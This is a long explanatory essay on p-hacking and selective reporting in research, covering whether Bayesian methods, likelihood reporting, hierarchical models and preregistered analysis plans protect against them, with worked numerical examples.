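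Schimmack examined highly cited articles by 71 social psychologists and found control variables in only 8.6% of the experiments. If researchers who tried adding one control reported the version with it half of the time, at most 17.2% of the experiments could have been analysed both ways. Schimmack thinks the true share is much lower, because a single control barely raises the chance of a significant result.

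This is a good argument about experiments, but it does not apply to observational research, where control variables are routine and can change an estimate far more. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, a survey of 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, gives some support to Schimmack's emphasis on unpublished studies. Not submitting valid negative studies for publication was the practice that the most respondents (17.5%) reported doing frequently.

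Schimmack also estimated how many of the significant results were false. In the highly cited articles, 89% of the tests were significant. From the distribution of the significant results, Schimmack inferred that only about 26% would have been significant if researchers had reported every test. If so, at most 15% of the significant results were false positives. This limit assumes that researchers detected every real effect, which leaves the most room for false hypotheses. In 100 tests, about 78 hypotheses would then be false and give 4 false positives, while the other 22 would give true positives. False positives would therefore make up 4 of the 26 significant results, or about 15%.

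*False False Positive Psychology*, a post on the same blog, draws on such estimates to argue that massive p-hacking of non-existent effects is the exception. In its simulation of the Beatles experiment, the simulated researcher found a significant result in about 40% of attempts at the first look at the data, and in 77% overall. Even determined p-hackers would therefore have some failed studies to hide. The post accepts that p-hacking greatly exaggerates real effects, and that practices vary. It estimates the risk of a false positive at 76% for the ten social psychologists with the weakest evidence.

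The 15% estimate is very uncertain, since its confidence interval reaches 47%. The method also relies on the shape of the distribution of significant p-values, so it has the same weakness as the tests that Elliott and colleagues examined. If researchers reported the smallest of many p-values, false positives would look more like real effects, and the estimate could be too low.

### When p-hacking offsets publication bias

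P-hacking can even make the published average more accurate when journals publish only significant results. Suppose that five equally precise studies estimate the benefit of a treatment at 0, 1, 1.8, 2.2 and 3 points, and that an estimate is significant if it is at least 2. The average of all five is 1.6, but readers see only the two significant results, which average 2.6. If the researcher with 1.8 adjusts an outlier rule and gets 2.0, readers see three results with an average of 2.4, which is closer to 1.6. If journals had published all five studies, the same adjustment would have made the average less accurate by raising it from 1.6 to 1.64.

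*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It distinguishes slow p-hacking, where each attempt changes the p-value slightly, from fast p-hacking, where each attempt can change it a lot, as when a researcher discards an experiment and repeats it. In the paper's model, slow p-hacking increases the bias when journals are only mildly selective and reduces it when they are highly selective. Fast p-hacking never reduces the bias, because a new attempt is as likely as the first to produce a large overestimate.

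Cai and colleagues then applied a version of the model to research on nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, and to research on how development aid affects economic growth.

| | Nudges (standard deviations) | Development aid (partial correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true average effect | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Expected published average with publication bias alone | 0.96 | 0.12 |
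| Actual published average | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Change in bias due to p-hacking | −54% | +27% |

Cai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The calculation assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and that researchers repeat a study at most once. It also uses only the most significant estimate from each nudge study or aid paper, and neither estimate of the true average differs significantly from zero. P-hacking can do harm even if the average bias is smaller. In the example with five studies, it increased the number of papers claiming a significant benefit from two to three.

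The nudge results bunch visibly just above 1.96, while the aid results show no pronounced bunching. A reader who relied on bunching would have been more suspicious of the nudge studies, even though p-hacking seems to have reduced the bias in those studies and increased it in the aid studies. The economists Hristos Doucouliagos and Martin Paldam, who reviewed the aid literature, argue that aid researchers chose control variables to get positive and significant estimates.

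## Do Bayesian methods remove the problem?

A researcher who p-hacks is usually trying to get a p-value below .05, so one proposed remedy is to abandon p-values. The main alternative is Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and uses the data to turn it into an updated probability, the posterior. The update depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis. For two hypotheses,

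posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. If a hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 4 and the Bayes factor in its favour is 8, its odds become 2 to 1.

This calculation does not depend on results that did not occur, and some Bayesians conclude that p-hacking cannot affect their analyses. They are largely right about one form of p-hacking, deciding when to stop collecting data.

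### Why the stopping rule need not matter

*likelihood not pvalue faq* gives the example of a coin that lands heads five times in a row and then tails. A researcher who had planned six flips would not have a significant result, because the chance that a fair coin gives at least five heads in six flips is 7/64 (p = .11). A researcher who had planned to stop at the first tail would have a significant result from the same flips, because the chance of at least five heads before the first tail is 1/32 (p = .03).

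If the coin lands heads with probability θ, this exact sequence has probability θ⁵(1 − θ) under either plan, so the likelihood is the same. That probability is 0.067 for a coin that lands heads five times in six and 0.016 for a fair coin, so the Bayes factor is 4.3 in favour of the biased coin. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about the unknown quantities in a model is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data for every possible value of those quantities. The researcher's plan for stopping is not part of that function. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage made this argument in a 1963 article.

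A researcher could still keep flipping in the hope of a misleading result, but this seldom works. In the FAQ's simulation, someone who flips a fair coin up to 300 times has a 1.4% chance of reaching a point where the flips favour "55% heads" over "fair" by 20 to 1. Someone who waits for p < .05 will succeed 21% of the time, even if they must flip the coin at least 30 times. The comparison is a little unfair, since 20 to 1 is the stricter standard. But if the null hypothesis is true and fully specified, the chance that a likelihood ratio against it ever reaches k is at most 1/k, whereas no such limit applies to a researcher who waits for p < .05.

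The argument is weaker for the Bayes factors that researchers commonly use. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, half of them with no effect, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The posterior odds were still accurate. When they were 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, it was true about 3.5 times as often as the alternative. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept this result but point out that Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. Researchers often use default priors instead, which are chosen for convenience and may not describe anyone's beliefs. The odds can then become inaccurate for particular true values if the results determine when the researcher stops. With some default priors, even the Bayes factor itself depends on the stopping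 rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) likewise concludes that whether Bayes factors can handle such stopping depends on the models, the priors and the goal of the analysis.

### Why choosing the analysis is different

The two researchers with the coin had the same data and the same model, but a researcher who chooses variables, subgroups, transformations or exclusions is choosing the data or the model. In the late-night example, an analyst who excludes the slow person calculates the likelihood of 39 reaction times instead of 40, and one who takes logarithms assumes a different model of how reaction times vary. The likelihood principle applies within each of these analyses but does not determine which to use.

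Suppose each analyst compares the hypothesis of no effect with an alternative in which the effect has a normal prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. Without the slow person, the Bayes factor is 2.6 in favour of an effect. With everyone included, it is 1.5 in favour of no effect. Neither is strong evidence, but they favour opposite conclusions, and a researcher who has calculated both can report either one.

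A reader who sees only the favourable analysis has filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone selected before passing it on. The reader should then ask how probable the report is under each hypothesis, not how probable the data would be without selection. Suppose the prior probability of an effect is 0.1. The table compares a single planned test with a search through many analyses.

| | One planned test | Search through many analyses |
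|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reported finding if the effect is real | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a reported finding if there is no effect | 0.05 | 0.607 |
| Bayes factor for the report | 16 | 1.6 |
| Posterior probability of an effect | 0.64 | 0.15 |

For the planned test, the posterior is (0.1 × 0.80) / (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64. The 0.607 is the false-positive rate that Simmons and colleagues found when they combined four kinds of flexibility. The 0.95 is an assumed chance of detecting a real effect, but it makes little difference, since raising it to 1 would still give a posterior of 0.15. A reader who doesn't know about the search will therefore think the effect is probably real, when the result should barely change their mind.

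*Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (Giordano, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a dishonest research assistant keeps taking measurements until one is very close to 20 and reports only that one. A simple Bayesian analysis would put the true value at about 20. But the assistant would have reported a measurement close to 20 whatever the true value was, so the report is equally probable under every hypothesis and the correct posterior is the same as the prior.

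Giordano notes that Edwards and his colleagues had restricted their argument to stopping rules that are certain to take effect eventually. They knew that other rules could be informative, but the only example they could think of was a joke about a naturalist who tries to count the lions drinking at a watering hole and has to flee from them before any drinks. Strictly speaking, though, the assistant's error comes from discarding the other measurements, not from the stopping rule. Someone who had all the measurements could ignore the reason for stopping.

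If a researcher repeats the 300-flip search twenty times with one fair coin and reports only the best run, the chance of a 20-to-1 ratio in favour of bias rises from 1.4% to about 25%. The combined data from all twenty runs would nearly always favour a fair coin.

A reader who knew exactly how the researcher selected the result could include the selection in the likelihood. But readers seldom know this and cannot work it out from the published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that published test statistics alone cannot set an upper limit on how much selective reporting has distorted a literature.

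### Searching for a favourable Bayes factor

Simonsohn (2014), in *Posterior-Hacking*, found that Bayesian methods would not have exposed the Beatles experiment. The Bayesian 95% interval for the difference in age was almost the same as the conventional one, and both supported the conclusion that the song had made the students younger.

Simonsohn then simulated studies of effects that did not exist. The simulated researcher could add 10 people to each group of 20, choose among three outcomes, drop a condition and drop outliers. Many Bayesians treat a Bayes factor above 3 as sufficient evidence of an effect, which in Simonsohn's tests is roughly as strict as requiring p < .01. With all four options, the researcher got p < .01 in 20.1% of studies and a Bayes factor above 3 in 20.8%. Adding people alone raised the rates only to 1.7% and 1.8%.

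The chance of a favourable report when there is no effect is part of Bayes' rule, as in the table above. If that chance rises from about 1% to 20.8%, a report of a Bayes factor above 3 is much weaker evidence, even for a Bayesian who objects to judging Bayes factors by their false-positive rates.

### When selection does no harm

There is a serious argument on the other side, which the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1994. A posterior already takes the data into account, so Dawid reasoned that it must be the same whether the researcher chose a quantity in advance or "in the light of the data". *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) states the condition for this precisely. If y is the data and θ the unknown quantity, then

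p(θ | y) = p(θ | y, reported)

provided that, once y is known, the decision to report does not depend on θ in any other way. The equation is correct, but y must include everything that influenced the decision. If the researcher chose one analysis because nine others had failed, the results of those nine must be part of y.

Dawid's argument also depends on a good prior. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 genes, most with very small effects, and a noisy measurement of each. A standard procedure selected the 932 genes with the most extreme measurements. Yekutieli then calculated 95% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 95% probability. When the prior matched the actual spread of the effects, it allowed for the exaggeration in most of the extreme measurements, and 95.3% of the intervals for the selected genes contained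 the true value. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely and which many analysts would consider neutral, the intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all genes but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

Even the correct prior is not enough if the researcher keeps producing results for the same quantity until one is favourable. Yekutieli gives an example about students whose true ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and who take a test with an error of the same size. If a college admits only those who score above 0, the best estimate for an admitted student who scored 1 is 0.5, just as it would be without selection. If instead every student can retake the test until they score above 0, and the college sees only the final score, the best estimate for a student who scored 1 is about 0.1, because weak students also end up with passing scores.

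*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves the general rule for the first situation, that no correction is needed when selection applies to the true values and the data together. P-hacking is like the retakes, because the researcher has one question with one true answer and tries new analyses until one passes.

### Choices that Bayesian analysis adds

A Bayesian analyst still has to choose variables, subgroups, transformations and exclusions, and must make further choices, including the prior. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) warns that the prior gives researchers even more discretion. The table shows how the width of the prior changes the results in the late-night example, with the slow person excluded.

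| Standard deviation of the prior for the effect | Estimated effect, if there is one | Bayes factor in favour of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 21 milliseconds | 2.2 |
| 40 milliseconds | 33 milliseconds | 2.6 |
| 200 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds | 0.85 |
| 1,000 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds | 0.17 |

In the last row, the Bayes factor favours "no effect" by nearly 6 to 1. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on huge effects, such as 800 milliseconds, which fit the data very poorly, so the hypothesis of some effect fits poorly on average. The last two rows give practically the same estimate but very different Bayes factors. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, consider this a serious weakness of Bayes factors, because analysts often choose a wide prior believing that its details will not matter.

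The analyst can also decide whether the prior includes effects in both directions. With a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, allowing only effects in the predicted direction raises the Bayes factor from 2.6 to 5.1, which passes the threshold of 3 but not a threshold of 10. In *Discussion points for Bayesian inference* (Aczel, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2020), twelve specialists in Bayesian methods disagreed about how to choose priors and whether to use standard thresholds at all. Statistical software supplies default settings, but an analyst can change them after seeing a disappointing result.

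The analyst also chooses the likelihood, which depends on a model of how the data arose. The Psychonomic Society's *Freedom of choice vs. undisclosed flexibility* describes a project in which 17 teams fitted models of decision-making to the same 14 sets of reaction times. No two teams used the same procedure, but their conclusions mostly agreed, so an analyst cannot always change the result much by choosing a different model.

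Even a flat prior involves a choice, because the probabilities it gives depend on the scale used. Suppose an analyst knows only that a task takes between 10 and 20 minutes. A flat prior on the number of minutes gives a 50% probability that it takes less than 15. In tasks per hour, the range is 3 to 6, and taking less than 15 minutes means a rate above 4. A flat prior on tasks per hour therefore gives a 67% probability that the task takes less than 15 minutes.

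Flat priors can also make weak evidence look strong. In the first experiment in Bem's article on sensing the future, participants guessed where on a screen an erotic picture would appear. They were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gelman and Loken calculate that a flat prior gives a probability of over 99% that the true rate is above 50%. They reject this prior because earlier attempts to demonstrate such abilities had not been very successful. With a flat prior, even an estimate one standard error above zero gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive. Gelman and Yao observe that anyone who regularly bet at the corresponding odds of 5 to 1 would lose money.

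An unusual prior is at least easier to notice than an undisclosed exclusion if researchers report the prior, but many do not. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, cites a review of 99 articles, of which 55.6% did not report the prior's settings and 87.9% did not check how other priors would change the results. Kruschke recommends reporting both, but adds that the guidelines assume researchers have not hidden inconvenient findings and are not designed to prevent them from doing so.

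### What sceptical priors can do

A sceptical prior gives more probability to small effects or to no effect. Gelman and Yao suggest that a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the estimate, would often be more reasonable than a flat one. This prior halves every estimate, and for an estimate two standard errors above zero, it lowers the probability of a positive effect from 97.5% to 92%.

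The same prior is not sceptical enough for Bem's result, where it still gives a probability of 96%. A normal prior assumes some effect in one direction or the other, even if tiny. Someone who doubts that people can sense the future at all should put most of the prior on exactly 50%. Bem's data favour even the best-fitting alternative over 50% by only a little more than 20 to 1, so a reader who started with a one-in-a-thousand probability of an effect would end with about 2%.

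A prior cannot correct for a hidden search, because it describes what someone believed before seeing the data, not how the researcher selected the data. In the worked example, a reader who mistakenly used the Bayes factor of 16 would need a prior of about 0.01 instead of 0.1 to reach the correct posterior of 0.15. With that prior, the reader would be too sceptical of a researcher who had run only one planned test.

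### What hierarchical models can do

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, treats the effects in several subgroups as related and estimates them together. Classical corrections such as Bonferroni's leave each estimate where it is and demand stronger evidence. Hierarchical models instead move the estimates towards each other, as Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. In the simplest case,

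new estimate = overall average + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (subgroup estimate − overall average)

where s is the standard error of each subgroup estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between subgroups. If the subgroups really differ a lot, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. If the differences are mostly noise, it is close to 0.

Suppose a trial estimates the benefit of a treatment in five age groups, each with a standard error of 4 points, and the estimates have a variance of 25. Noise accounts for 4² = 16 of this variance, so real differences account for the remaining 9, a fraction of 9/25 = 0.36.

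| Age group | Separate estimate | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 40–49 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 60–69 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 70 and over | 4 | 3.4 |

A researcher who looked only at separate estimates could report that the treatment works remarkably well for people in their fifties (z = 2.5, p = .01) and may harm people in their forties. The hierarchical model nearly halves the first estimate and changes the second from an apparent harm to a small benefit.

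Gelman and colleagues argue that from this perspective the problem of multiple comparisons "can disappear entirely". In the example, the model removes much of the exaggeration only because it includes all five groups. If the researcher includes only the people in their fifties, the model has no overall average to move the estimate towards. With a flat prior, the estimate remains 10 and the probability of a benefit is over 99%. Gelman and Loken make the same criticism of an analysis of Bem's data that uses only the highlighted comparison.

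The model also needs enough groups. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) points out that τ is hard to estimate from only a few groups, so the fraction of 0.36 in this example is very uncertain. Gelman and Loken, who recommend such models, say that the practical difficulties are "not trivial" and that results can depend on the assumptions when there are few comparisons.

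### What averaging over control variables can do

Bayesian model averaging avoids choosing a single set of control variables. The analyst runs a regression with each set and calculates a posterior probability for each resulting model:

posterior probability of a model ∝ prior probability × average likelihood of the data under the model

(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".) The final estimate is the average of the models' estimates, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose that two optional controls give four models, with estimates of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0 points and posterior probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The weighted average is about 1.5. A researcher who searched for the most favourable model would report 3.0, about twice as much. Disagreement between the models also widens the final credible interval, so readers can see that the result depends on the controls.

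But the weights depend on how well each model predicts the data, not on whether its controls make sense. In the earlier example of the useless drug that causes nausea, clinic visits predict the illness very well, so model averaging would give nearly all the weight to the model that controls for them, which would make the drug look protective. The analyst has to exclude such controls beforehand on causal grounds. A researcher could also get a favourable average by leaving out the sets of controls that give unfavourable estimates.

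Averaging over exclusions and transformations is harder than averaging over controls. Models with different controls are all fitted to the same outcomes from the same people, so their likelihoods can be compared. But the likelihood of 39 reaction times cannot be compared with the likelihood of 40, and comparing a model of times with a model of their logarithms requires a correction for the change of scale. For the slow person, a better solution is to keep all 40 people and use a model in which each response is either an ordinary reaction or a lapse of attention. The model can then estimate the probability that the 1,100-millisecond response was a lapse, so the researcher no longer has to choose whether to exclude it.

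### Reporting likelihoods instead of p-values

Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposes in his dialogue *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis* that researchers publish their raw data with likelihood functions instead of p-values or posteriors. Readers could then apply their own priors.

This would solve some problems. The result would not depend on why the researcher stopped collecting data. Researchers would have less reason to search for a favourable analysis because they would have no significance threshold to reach. A result that favoured "no effect" would also count as evidence. Two studies, one finding a large effect and the other a tiny one, would no longer appear to agree just because both were significant. Independent studies would also be simple to combine. If one favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1 and another by 9 to 1, together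 they favour it by 36 to 1.

Yudkowsky also claims that likelihoods have no equivalent of p-hacking, and that they cannot deceive anyone "unless you are literally lying about the data or omitting data". Omitting data is a large exception, since researchers who p-hack often do it without stating anything false. *likelihoods not pvalues*, another page supporting the proposal, states that the researcher's only degree of freedom is the set of hypotheses. That is true of the coin, where the researcher has just one sequence of flips to report. In the Beatles experiment, a researcher would still have had to choose the songs, the outcome and the control variable before calculating any likelihood.

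The defence of this claim relies on a theorem called conservation of expected evidence. A person's prior must equal the average of the posteriors they expect to have, so they cannot expect an honest experiment to push their belief in a particular direction. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the reader knows how the evidence reached them. In the worked example, a reader who believes that every study ran one planned test would raise their probability from 0.10 to 0.64 after a reported finding and lower it to 0.02 after a null result. If the studies did run one planned test, the reader's average probability would remain 0.10. If the researchers searched for a finding instead, they would report one in 64% of studies, and the reader's average probability would rise to 0.42.

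Multiplying likelihoods across studies makes this worse. If three independent studies each seem to favour an effect by 16 to 1, together they seem to favour it by 4,096 to 1. If all three came from the search in the worked example, the correct figure is about 4 to 1. A reader who initially gave the effect a probability of 0.1 should raise it to about 0.3, but would raise it above 0.99 by using the uncorrected figure.

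A likelihood can also mislead if someone chose the hypothesis after seeing the data. Yudkowsky acknowledges this with the example of 20 flips of a coin. The observed sequence is about a million times more likely if the coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence than if the coin was fair. The rigging hypothesis is still not credible, because there were about a million like it to choose from, and each deserves a correspondingly tiny prior. It would be far more credible if someone had written it down before the first flip. For the same reason, a reader who sees a strong likelihood ratio for women over 60 with mild disease needs to know whether the researcher chose that group in advance.

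Supporters of the proposal accept some of these limits. *likelihoods not pvalues* states that likelihoods would not solve every problem and that science also needs open data and preregistration, a dated public record of hypotheses and planned analyses. With open data, readers could calculate the likelihoods that a researcher had left out, but only from the data the researcher shared. If the Beatles researchers had published a file covering only the students and measures in their original report, nobody could have discovered from it what they had left out.

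## What does an analysis plan have to settle in advance?

Suppose that, before the first student arrived, the Beatles researchers had promised in a public document to compare "When I'm Sixty-Four" with "Kalimba" in 20 students, using age calculated from birth date as the outcome and holding father's age constant. The p-value of .040 would then have been correct, and they would have had only a 5% chance of getting any significant result to report.

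An analysis plan is a more detailed form of preregistration, in which researchers fix the variables, sample, transformations and tests in advance. Without preregistration, a reader who trusts a p-value usually has to assume that the researchers would have analysed other data in the same way. In *How is preregistration like random sampling and controlled experimentation*, Gelman compares preregistration with random sampling and random assignment. Pollsters can work without a random sample, and economists without an experiment, but both then have to defend extra assumptions.

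A plan prevents the results from influencing the choice of analysis, but the chosen analysis can still be wrong. If researchers plan in advance to control for clinic visits, the useless drug that causes nausea will still appear to prevent an illness. Removing every value more than 2 standard deviations from its group's average still gives a false-positive rate of about 11%, even if the researchers registered the rule years earlier.

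### Four kinds of advance record

| Record | What researchers fix | What they can still choose after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Treatments, participants and main outcomes | Much of the analysis |
| Short preregistration | Hypothesis, outcome, main test, exclusions and sample size, in a few sentences each | Anything those sentences leave open |
| Full analysis plan | Every variable, exclusion, transformation, model and correction | Only what they did not foresee |
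| Registered report | The same, after reviewers have commented | The same, but a journal has already accepted the article in principle, so a significant result gains them less |

Medicine adopted registration first. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, recount that a 1997 American law led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and since 2007 American law has also required researchers to report results. The registry now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*.

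*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (ICH, 1998), usually called E9, made full analysis plans an international standard for drug trials. It is a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. In the version published by the FDA, the American drug regulator, only planned analyses count as confirmatory. Researchers describe the main analysis in the trial's protocol and may put the technical details in a separate plan. They must finalise that plan before breaking the blind (finding out who received which treatment) and record both dates.

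Economists started using analysis plans later. Casey and colleagues believe that David Neumark was the first to do so, for a study of the American minimum wage increases of 1996 and 1997. Economists were still discussing a registry in 2012 but had one by January 2016. Aronow, Green and colleagues (2016) used it to file the plan for *Reducing Teen Births among Latinas*, a trial of radio messages.

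Psychologists mostly use short forms on websites such as AsPredicted, which has eight fields, to register their analysis plans. In 2013, journals began to offer registered reports, which are reviewed before the study starts. This early review can also improve the study. An editor who commented on Gelman's post had organised a conference this way and found that researchers were willing to invest more in collecting data, which led to larger samples and better measures.

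### Vague and binding entries

Researchers can follow a plan exactly and still search for a favourable result if its entries are vague. The table shows two possible plans for the late-night experiment, in which 40 people each pressed a button once and one of them took 1,100 milliseconds.

| Choice | Vague entry | Binding entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Reaction time | Natural logarithm of the time in milliseconds, whatever the distribution looks like |
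| Control variables | Relevant personal characteristics | Age in years, as a straight-line effect, and nothing else |
| Exclusions | Outliers | Only people for whom the equipment recorded a fault, never because of the time itself |
| Subgroups | Differences between types of people | Two interaction tests, with age in years and with sex, each at a threshold of .025 |
| Main test | An appropriate test | Two-tailed test of the difference between groups at .05 |
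| If assumptions fail | Adjust the analysis as necessary | No change, because the p-value comes from shuffling the group labels 10,000 times |

The vague plan permits all twelve specifications considered earlier, including those that control for tiredness, so the researcher could report a t of 2.1 and truthfully write that the analysis followed the plan. The binding plan permits only the specification that gives a t of 0.3.

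An analysis plan should name the control variables and specify the form of each, because each can enter a regression in several ways. Age can be included in years, in bands, or in years together with its square, and education as years of schooling or as the highest qualification. A promise to "control for age and education" therefore allows at least six regressions. For subgroups, researchers should specify any cut-points, the expected direction of the difference, the interaction test and its corrected significance threshold. A cut-point can be a number or a rule that ignores the outcome, such as the median of the whole sample. With six characteristics, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from .05 to .0083.

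Under E9, the main analysis of a randomised trial should usually include everyone randomised, as far as possible. Leaving out patients who did not follow the treatment can cause severe bias, because both the treatment and the patient's health may affect who follows it. Under the FDA text, researchers can safely remove patients who should never have entered the trial only if they measure the entry criterion before randomisation, judge violations objectively, check all patients equally closely, and remove everyone who fails the criterion. If they looked harder for violations among treated patients who did badly, the treatment would appear better than it is.

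A plan to use a different test "if the data are not normal" should specify how normality will be checked, what result will trigger the change, and which test will be used instead. Choosing a method that does not assume normality is often simpler.

One way to find parts of a plan that are not specific enough is to write the analysis code in advance and run it on invented data, as Gelman did for a preregistered replication. Writers can miss ambiguities in their own sentences. A researcher who commented on Gelman's post had worked on a randomised trial whose registration could be read in two ways. A reviewer read it differently from the team and accused the team of changing its plan. The team could show what it had originally intended only because an earlier grant proposal had been clearer.

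### Two opposite stories from one project

Casey and colleagues showed what an analysis plan can prevent by using their own data to support two false conclusions. They studied GoBifo, a project in Sierra Leone funded by the World Bank after the country's civil war. It gave villages grants of $4,667, about $100 per household, for local projects such as latrines and training. It also set up village committees and required them to involve women and people under 35, to try to make village politics more democratic. Casey and colleagues randomly assigned 118 villages to the project and 118 to a comparison group.

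The researchers wrote the plan in three steps. In October 2005, before assigning the villages, they agreed on a list of hypotheses with the project's managers, so that nobody could later claim the project had pursued other goals. In August 2009, while staff were entering the follow-up data, they archived a detailed plan listing the regressions and the outcomes under each hypothesis. In March 2010, they added a supplement for outcomes from a surprise return visit.

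Casey and colleagues measured 334 outcomes, so about 17 would be significant at the .05 level even if the project had changed nothing. They therefore combined the outcomes under each hypothesis into an index. They coded every outcome so that higher values were better, divided it by its standard deviation in the comparison villages, and averaged the outcomes with equal weights. They then corrected the p-values for the number of hypotheses.

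The project improved facilities and the local economy, with an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations (standard error 0.03). The average effect on village institutions was 0.03 standard deviations (standard error 0.02), which was not significant. When the researchers offered every village vouchers for building materials if it raised matching funds, 62 project villages and 64 comparison villages used them. One of the nine hypotheses about institutions, on participation in local government, had a p-value of .045 before correction for multiple testing and .32 after it.

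Individual outcomes would have allowed more exciting conclusions. Casey and colleagues picked six that suggested the project had weakened institutions and seven that suggested it had strengthened them. The table shows three of each, all significant at .05 before correction. (The researchers had given every village a tarpaulin and checked five months later what had become of it.)

| Story | Outcome | Comparison villages | Difference in project villages |
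|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | Village could show researchers the tarpaulin | 84% | −12 points |
| Weakened | Person voted in the 2008 local election | 85% | −4 points |
| Weakened | Person wanted to join the village committee | 36% | −4 points |
| Strengthened | Someone took minutes at the last village meeting | 30% | +14 points |
| Strengthened | Person belonged to a women's group | 24% | +6 points |
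| Strengthened | Person agreed that the young can be good leaders | 76% | +4 points |

A critic of foreign aid could have written that compulsory meetings had exhausted the villagers and put them off politics, while a supporter could have written that democratic habits had spread.

Writing the plan in advance would not have ruled out either story if the plan had listed 334 outcomes with a separate test for each. The actual plan protected against both because it grouped the outcomes into indices and made those indices the main test.

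Casey and colleagues also described the plan's weaknesses. It called for analyses with and without control variables, with and without the 2005 data, and at the level of villages, households and individuals, but did not designate a main analysis. The conclusions were the same in all of them. While writing the article, they added a twelfth hypothesis and the division between facilities and institutions, and disclosed both additions. BITSS's *A pre-analysis plan example* reports that an unregistered World Bank evaluation of the same project found more positive effects, but that it is hard to tell whether selective reporting was the reason.

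### Decisions that nobody foresaw

Another researcher who commented on Gelman's post, an alcohol researcher, imagined promising to keep all outliers and then finding someone who reported 9,000 drinks last Monday. Keeping that number would be absurd, but a promise to remove "unreasonable" values would be too loose, because researchers could set the cutoff at many different numbers of drinks.

Researchers can write if-then rules that specify how they will make a choice once they see the data. Casey and colleagues dropped questions about local taxes because fewer than 1% of people knew the answers in 2005, and later thought they should have set a threshold beforehand. Under such a rule, the analysis still depends on the data, so the false-positive rate can rise. But in a randomised experiment, anyone can measure that rate by applying the complete rule to data with shuffled treatment labels and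 counting the false positives. Rubin's objection that nobody can calculate the error rate of forking paths then no longer applies.

**Standing procedures.** Lin and Green (2016) suggest in *Standard Operating Procedures* that a laboratory write down its default answers to common problems once, for use in all its studies. The Green Lab at Columbia University applies its defaults only where a study's plan does not cover a problem. One default is not to exclude people who guess an experiment's purpose. The laboratory continues to revise these procedures, so a plan that relies on them should cite a dated version.

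**Analysis with the labels hidden.** An analyst who does not know who stayed up late can decide how to handle the slow response and still run a valid test, because random assignment makes the labels unrelated to the response times if a late night has no effect. This method can therefore ensure valid p-values, although Gelman writes that only preregistration can. E9 recommends this kind of blind review at the end of a trial, when researchers can still update their rules for missing values and outliers. They can also ask whoever recorded an impossible value to check it. The method fails if other data reveal the groups. For example, if a drug often causes nausea, an analyst who can see which patients felt sick can often tell who took it.

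Researchers can hold back part of the data, explore the remainder freely, register the most promising analysis and test it on the held-back part. This lets them pursue patterns they didn't expect, but it reduces statistical power. If the full sample would give 80% power, testing on 70% of it gives about 65%. They can use the held-back part for only one test, because trying a second analysis on it would be searching again. The held-back part also has the same confounders and faulty measurements as the explored part, so testing on it protects only against chance findings.

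When none of these measures helps, researchers can depart from the plan and explain why. If the plan has no procedure for outliers, E9 requires at least two analyses, one with the actual values and one that removes or reduces the outliers' influence. Casey and colleagues accept some flexibility if researchers provide "full transparency", including a record of what they planned and when.

### Commitment and disclosure

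Simmons and colleagues originally proposed a lighter remedy, which consists mostly of disclosure. Under their six rules, researchers must:

1. decide when to stop collecting data before they begin, and report how they decided
2. collect at least 20 observations per group, or explain why this would cost too much
3. list every variable they collected
4. report every experimental condition, including those that failed
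5. report the results with any excluded observations put back
6. report the results without any control variables

Of the six rules, only the one on when to stop collecting data requires a decision in advance. Even so, a report of the Beatles experiment that followed all six would have revealed the song and measures that were left out, and that the result depended on controlling for father's age. Simmons and colleagues thought such a report would have been almost impossible to publish. They also advised researchers to use the word "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender". Someone who hides a measure then has to write something false, which is much riskier for their career than leaving the measure out.

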